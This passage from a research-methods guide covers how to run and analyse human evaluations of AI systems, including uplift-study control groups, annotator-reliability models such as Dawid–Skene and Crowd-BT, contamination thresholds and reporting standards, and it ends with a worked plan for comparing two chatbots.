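A reviewer's judgement that a question is easy also doesn't show how consistently people would answer it. If someone gets each question right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. Since the benchmark measures consistency, a fair comparison would have to measure it in people too.

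### Control groups that work without AI

To test whether AI helps people, researchers need to compare people who have access to it with a control group that doesn't. In safety research, these trials are called uplift studies. They can show, for example, whether a model helps novices with laboratory tasks that could be dangerous.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured benefit shrinks. Provided that AI helps everyone who uses it equally,

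measured benefit = true benefit × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Suppose novices complete a task 20% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it, a true benefit of 30 percentage points. If everyone in the AI group uses AI but 30% of the control group does too, the controls succeed 29% of the time and the measured benefit falls to 21 points. The trial then needs roughly twice as many participants to detect the smaller difference. In a safety evaluation, this error makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

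Researchers who know how many people used AI in each group can correct the estimate. Here they would divide 21 by 0.7, which gives 30 again. They should not exclude the controls who used AI, because those people may have struggled most. The remaining controls would then be unusually capable, and the benefit would look too small. Neither approach works if participants hide their AI use.

The right control group also depends on the question. According to a definition that *STREAM* quotes, uplift studies compare AI with "status quo tools", such as internet search. For many people, those tools now include other chatbots. To measure how much a new model adds to what is already available, a developer could give the controls an older model. A trial of how much AI helps overall needs controls who use no AI, not even the AI answers that search engines display.

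Finding such people is becoming difficult, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found with software developers. In its first trial, published in 2025, AI tools slowed down 16 experienced developers who had expected to work faster, Fortune reported. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial that randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so the same developer worked both ways.

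In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the new data was unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who joined. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. It was also hard to measure the time spent on a task when a developer had several AI agents working at once.

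This kind of selection can hide most of a benefit. If half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save 5%, the average saving is 22.5%. If everyone in the first group refuses to work without AI, the measured saving will be 5%. No one has broken the rules, so closer monitoring of participants would not help.

METR estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, says that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data is "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The small measured savings are therefore not good evidence that AI barely helps.

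The same problem will affect human baselines in any profession that relies on AI. Programmers who agree to take a test without AI may be unusually skilled at working without it, or may have found it less useful. Those who normally use AI may also be out of practice at working without it. Higher pay would attract some of the people who now refuse. Asking developers to list their tasks before they learn about the no-AI condition would reduce the number of tasks they hold back, although they could still drop out later.

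### Remote, supervised and in-person testing

Researchers can test people remotely without supervision, watch them over a video call while they share their screens, or bring them to a test center.

| | Remote, unsupervised | Supervised online | In person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest | Adds a supervisor's time | Highest |
| Sample | Large and widely spread | Excludes people who don't want to be watched | People who can travel to the site |
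| Control over AI use | Rules and technical obstacles | Supervisor sees the shared screen, but may miss a phone | Supervisor can see or remove devices |

*HumanVQA* paid its online participants $14 an hour, or $21 for 90 minutes. ARC Prize Foundation paid $115 to $140 for a session of that length, five to seven times as much, before bonuses and the cost of the center. Its fees for 486 participants came to at least $55,000. Supervising people online could cost much less. If one supervisor earns $30 an hour and watches five people at once, supervision adds $6 per participant per hour.

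In-person testing can control some conditions less well than online testing. *HumanVQA* also tested 20 people in a laboratory, where a chin rest fixed their distance from the screen. As in the online test, people did best when they read the question first and took their time. But images meant to appear for 80 milliseconds stayed on screen for more than 100 milliseconds in 16% of the laboratory trials, compared with 0.2% of the online ones. The researchers suspect that the eye-tracking software slowed the browser.

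A sensible compromise is to test most participants remotely and a smaller group in person on the same questions. If the remote group scores much higher, some of its members may have used AI. But this comparison can reveal only extensive AI use. With 100 remote and 30 in-person participants, and a standard deviation of 10 points in individual scores, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 4 points. If people score 70% on their own and 10% of the remote answers came from a model that scores 95%, the remote average would rise by only 2.5 points, which is within that margin.

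The comparison is more sensitive on questions that models answer correctly and people usually miss, such as the 18 that *HumanVQA* found. If people get such questions right 40% of the time and a model always does, the same amount of copying raises the remote score on them by 6 points. The researcher should choose these questions using a separate group's answers, because questions picked for being hard for one group will make that group look worse than it is.

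## Analysing and reporting the results

After data collection, a researcher can still give reliable annotators more weight and work out how much contamination would overturn the conclusion, but can't change who took part or how carefully they read.

### Estimating answers and error rates together

When several people judge the same items, their disagreements show who makes more mistakes, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for estimating each person's error rates this way, to deal with errors in patient records. It starts with guessed answers, uses them to estimate the error rates, and uses those rates to improve the answers. It repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

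Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl judge whether each of 20 chatbot answers contains a factual error. All three agree on ten answers. On the other ten, Ana is outvoted twice, Ben twice and Carl six times. For simplicity, assume half the answers contain an error and each person is as accurate on answers with errors as on those without.

The first guess is the majority vote. Ana and Ben each match it on 18 of 20 answers (90%), and Carl matches it on 14 (70%).

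The next step is to reconsider the answers using these accuracies. When Carl disagrees with the others, either Ana and Ben are both right and he is wrong (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243), or they are both wrong and he is right (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007). The majority has a 97% probability of being right (0.243/0.250). When Ana disagrees with Ben and Carl, the same calculation gives 0.063 against 0.027, so the majority has only a 70% probability of being right.

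The accuracies then need updating. Carl received full credit for the four answers on which he formed a majority with Ana or Ben, but now he gets only 0.7 of a point for each. His accuracy drops to 65%, which makes those majorities even less certain.

| | First round | Second round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of Ana and Ben | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Accuracy of Carl | 70% | 65% | 63% |
| Majority is right when Carl disagrees | 97% | 97% | 97% |
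| Majority is right when Ana or Ben disagrees | 70% | 65% | 63% |

The Dawid–Skene method shows that six of these ten two-to-one decisions are fairly safe and four should be checked again, whereas a simple majority vote would treat all ten alike.

The full method also estimates how common each answer is and each annotator's error rate for each true answer, so it can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which two of three annotators put an item in category 1, but the estimated probability that it belongs there is only 11%. The probability is low because category 1 is rare, the two annotators who chose it often do so wrongly, and the third seldom misses it.

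The method gives no weight to annotators whose mix of answers is the same whatever the truth, so it discounts random clickers without a separate exclusion rule. But it needs a lot of data. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the number of annotations has to grow at least in proportion to the number of annotators times the square of the number of possible answers. With five possible answers, each person has 20 error rates, far too many to estimate if each person judges only 20 items.

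### Crowd-BT for comparisons

A preference has no true answer in this sense, but a related method works for rankings. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced, adds a quality score η for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. If that model gives system A a probability p of beating B, then

probability that the annotator chooses A = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

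An annotator with η = 1 votes as the ordinary model predicts. At η = 0.5 the votes are random and don't affect the ranking, and at η = 0 they are the opposite of what the model predicts. In Liu and colleagues' model of carelessness, someone who is careful 80% of the time has an η of 0.9.

As before, the estimation alternates between the systems' scores and the η values. The researcher fits the scores assuming that everyone is reliable, uses them to estimate each η, and then refits them. If bad annotators may outnumber good ones, Chen and colleagues advise starting from results on gold items instead.

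Crowd-BT needs several systems because, with only two, different parameter values can fit the votes equally well. If A gets 62% of the votes, that could mean that A wins 62% of the time and every annotator has an η of 1, or that A wins 80% of the time and every annotator has an η of 0.7.

### When the methods fail

Both methods judge annotators by whether they fit the common pattern. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene method assumes each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators' errors are independent given the true answer. An annotator who tires halfway through violates the first assumption, but annotators who share a shortcut violate the second and do more damage. If three of five annotators always choose the longer reply, they agree perfectly, so the method treats the longer reply as correct and rates the two who read the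 text as less reliable.

People who consult language models can make the same mistakes together even if they use different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

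effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, φ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

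Human panels were not fully independent either, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Some of the models' "errors" may also be defensible readings, since people often disagree about the sentences used. But if the models depart from people in the same direction, that is still a problem for a study of human judgement. If participants all copy the same model, φ is 1 and they count as one vote, however many there are.

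Minorities with different values pose a different problem. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators reliably prefer brief replies and 30 reliably prefer detailed ones. When comparing systems that give brief replies with systems that give detailed ones, Crowd-BT would assign the 30 an η near zero. It would then count their votes in reverse, as further support for brief replies, so a 70–30 split would look almost unanimous. Chen and colleagues present this reversal as an advantage because it recovers information from malicious or misinformed annotators. That is reasonable when a correct ranking exists, as when annotators judge which of two texts is harder to read. When annotators represent the public, a group with low η may be a finding, and the researcher should report its preferences separately.

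### Why agreement is weak evidence

Researchers often defend their labels by showing that annotators agreed. Passonneau and Carpenter argued that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Good labels can have low agreement scores because the usual statistics subtract the agreement expected by chance, which is high when nearly all items have the same answer. If 95% of items belong to one category and two annotators are each right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of items but score only about 0.25 after this adjustment. Annotators can also agree on wrong answers because they share a bias or miss the same difficult cases.

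Language models make high agreement easy to obtain. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), repeated runs of a language model agreed very closely with one another, even at a setting chosen to vary its output. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with human coders about as much as the coders agreed among themselves, on both easier and harder tasks, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. Crowdworkers who started copying a model's answers would therefore probably look more like good coders.

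Suppose careful participants agree with each other, and with a certain model, on 60% of comparisons. If half of the participants copy the model's answers, overall agreement rises to 70%. A researcher might take the increase as a sign that the instructions had improved. Agreement is more useful with a baseline, which can come from a small group who did the same task under supervision. If the online participants agree much more than that group, copying is one possible reason.

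### How much contamination would reverse the result

Since no analysis can remove every bad response, it helps to know how many the conclusion could survive. The conclusion that people prefer A reverses when p, A's win rate among valid votes, falls below 0.5. Setting p to exactly 0.5 in the mixture formula, with w as the observed win rate, c as the share of bad votes and q as the rate at which they favor A, gives

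w = 0.5(1 − c) + cq = 0.5 + c(q − 0.5)

and solving for c gives the reversal threshold:

c* = (w − 0.5) / (q − 0.5)

If system A wins 54% of votes and bad responses favor it 80% of the time, bad responses could account for its entire lead once they make up about 13% of votes (0.04/0.30). If bad responses always favor A, 8% is enough.

| Observed win rate | Bad responses favor A 60% of the time | 80% | 100% |
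|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| 52% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| 54% | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| 60% | 100% | 33% | 20% |

The formula applies only when q is above 0.5, because random clicks and bad responses that favor B can't create a lead for A under this simple mixture.

Researchers can often estimate q without knowing who gave the bad responses. For people who always choose the longer reply, q is the share of pairs in which A's reply is longer. For people who ask a chatbot, researchers can give the same pairs to several popular language models and count how often they choose A.

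Whether a threshold is reassuring depends on the study. If chatbots contribute to 2% of responses, the upper end of the estimate for short comparisons on Prolific, they could account for all of A's lead when its win rate is 51%, but not when it is 54%, even if every assisted response favors A. The 9% found in studies that ask for writing is enough to turn a loss for A into a 54% win rate if all the assisted responses favor A, but not if 80% of them do.

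Carelessness is harder to measure. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, participants failed 11.6% of the checks on whether they had understood the task, which is close to the 13% threshold. But the researchers had built those checks from labels on which 7% to 25% of an earlier group disagreed with the majority, so many of the failures may be honest disagreement.

These thresholds treat the observed win rate as exact. The researcher can instead put the lower end of the confidence interval into the formula to find the contamination share at which the result stops being statistically significant. If the interval around 54% runs from 51% to 57% and q is 0.80, that share is about 3% rather than 13%.

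### Intervals and exclusions

Many studies collect dozens of votes from each person, and those votes are not independent, because someone who likes one system's style will tend to choose that system repeatedly. Suppose 100 people each vote 50 times. Treating the 5,000 votes as independent gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. But if two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each person's 50 votes are only as informative as about 8.5 independent ones. The study then has the precision of about 850 independent votes, and the margin of error is 3.4 points. A 52% win rate would be significant by the first calculation but not by the second.

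A simple solution is the bootstrap. The researcher draws participants at random from the sample, allowing repeats, keeps all the votes of each person drawn, and recalculates the win rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. If several people judged each prompt, the researcher should resample prompts as well, since system A may be better at some of them.

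Researchers need to set the rules for excluding participants before looking at the results. Three plausible time limits, two pass marks for gold items and the choice of whether to drop suspected chatbot users produce 12 versions of the same dataset. A researcher who tries them all can pick the one that favors the new product without fabricating any data. Publicly registering the rules in advance prevents this, or at least makes it visible.

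Readers also need the result without exclusions, because removing people can bias a comparison. If it is close to the result with exclusions, the exclusion rule hardly matters. If the two differ, the excluded people's votes may explain why. Random clicking would produce a win rate near 50% among them, while a strong preference for one system suggests that they either took a shortcut or have different tastes from the other participants.

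### What research papers leave out

Few papers on AI systems report enough for a reader to make these checks. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate medium-length or long text written by a model, all from major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They checked each paper for 20 details and gave credit for any information, however incomplete.

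| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities evaluated | 98% |
| Number of outputs judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure quality | 22% |
| Criteria for including or excluding annotators | 14% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
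| Filtering of the data, such as attention checks | 6% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, although Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16. Typical studies were also small, with a median of three annotators and 170 judged outputs among papers that gave the numbers. A win rate based on 170 independent votes has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between current systems.

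Some of the reporting gaps are less serious than they look. Many of these studies used students, experts or their own authors as annotators, so a recruitment platform or an attention check may not have applied. A study may also have used a safeguard without reporting it, but readers can't tell whether it did. This uncertainty matters more as researchers use human judgements to test whether language models can replace human judges.

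Mei and colleagues fit most of the details into one paragraph about their own study. However, that paragraph gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, while their methods section gives 81%. Generating such figures directly from the analysis code would avoid this kind of discrepancy.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, published by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues in July 2026, is a newer list of 14 items, each supported by more than two thirds of 80 experts. Most concern the researchers' own use of models, such as the exact version and prompts. Under the two items that affect participants, researchers should report how much human oversight there was when participants talked to a model, and how they handled personal data, including whether participants agreed to let a language model analyze it. The item on personal data would also be relevant to a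 researcher who pastes participants' comments into a chatbot to ask whether AI wrote them.

An item on sharing the conversations between participants and models narrowly missed the threshold with 66.2% of votes and is now optional. The researchers had merged an item on telling participants about the AI and debriefing them into a broader one on ethics, which received 56.2% and also became optional. The full template, *GUIDE-LLM*, has no item on whether participants used a language model themselves. A research team can therefore complete the checklist without mentioning assisted responding, so the team has to add its policy and findings on this itself.

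### A worked plan for comparing two chatbots

Suppose a developer wants to know whether American adults prefer a new chatbot, A, to the current one, B, for everyday advice. All the results below are invented.

The developer recruits from a direct panel that checks identity, such as Prolific, and reserves 70% of places for people who have completed fewer than 1,000 studies. A 54% win rate is the smallest that would justify replacing B, and detecting it with 80% probability takes about 1,230 independent votes. The developer plans for 400 people to judge 12 pairs each, which gives 4,800 votes on 600 prompts, or eight per prompt. If a pilot suggests a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same person and 0.15 between votes on the same prompt, the developer divides the number of votes by about 1 + 11 × 0.05 + 7 × 0.15, or 2.6. The 4,800 votes are then equivalent to about 1,850 independent ones,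 which is enough to allow for exclusions.

**Task and checks.** Replies average about 120 words, and the software randomizes which side they appear on. Participants can choose "equally good", which counts as half a win for each system, or "cannot judge", which doesn't count. Mixed in with the real pairs are six gold items, which have a known better reply and use replies from other systems. The worse reply is longer in three of them and on the left in three, so participants who always choose the longer reply or the same side will fail. Participants may get one gold item wrong. Someone who gets each item right 95% of the time has a 97% chance of passing, and someone who clicks at random has an 11% chance. The first two real pairs appear again at the end with the sides swapped, to measure how stable preferences are. No one is excluded for answering these differently. The session takes about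 half an hour and pays $7 per person, or $2,800 in total before platform fees.

The developer tells participants, "Please don't use ChatGPT or any other AI tool in this study. We want your own reaction, and there are no right answers." At the end, the developer asks whether they used one anyway and promises that the answer won't affect their pay. The developer explains in the consent form that the software records the time spent on each pair and whether participants copy text, but not what they type. The developer also uses the panel's bot detector if the survey software supports it.

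Before recruiting, the developer registers a rule that excludes anyone who misses two or more gold items, takes a median of less than ten seconds per pair, or reports using AI. Copying text alone does not exclude someone, because people may copy a phrase to look up a fact, but a secondary analysis leaves out everyone who copied text. The developer pays everyone who finishes.

The main result is system A's win rate after exclusions, with a bootstrap interval computed by resampling both people and prompts. The plan uses neither Dawid–Skene nor Crowd-BT, because there are only two systems and people may reasonably disagree about them.

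**Sensitivity analysis.** Suppose 352 people remain and A wins 54.0% of their votes, with an interval from 51.6% to 56.4%. A's reply is longer in 62% of pairs, and several language models choose A in 70%. If 2% of the remaining votes came from language models and 5% from people who picked the longer reply, the win rate among valid participants would be

(0.540 − 0.02 × 0.70 − 0.05 × 0.62) / 0.93 = 53.2%

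The same correction moves the interval to between 50.6% and 55.8%, so A still leads. If 10% of votes came from people who picked the longer reply, the lower end would drop to 50%, and the developer could no longer be confident that people prefer A.

The methods paragraph could then read:

> We compared chatbots A and B (versions and settings in the appendix) on 600 requests for everyday advice. We recruited 400 US adults through Prolific, reserving 70% of places for people with fewer than 1,000 completed studies, and paid each $7 for about 30 minutes. Each person compared 12 pairs of replies, with sides randomized. We registered the sample size, exclusion rule and analysis in advance, and asked participants not to use AI tools. We excluded 48 people (12%): 39 missed at least two of six gold items, six took a median of less than ten seconds per pair, and three reported using AI. Participants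 preferred A in 54.0% of comparisons (95% interval 51.6% to 56.4%, resampling participants and requests; ties count as half). Without exclusions, the figure was 53.4%. If 2% of the remaining votes came from language models and 5% from people who always chose the longer reply, the figure would be 53.2% (50.6% to 55.8%). We could not detect participants who consulted a chatbot about only a few pairs. The instructions, gold items and anonymized votes are available online.
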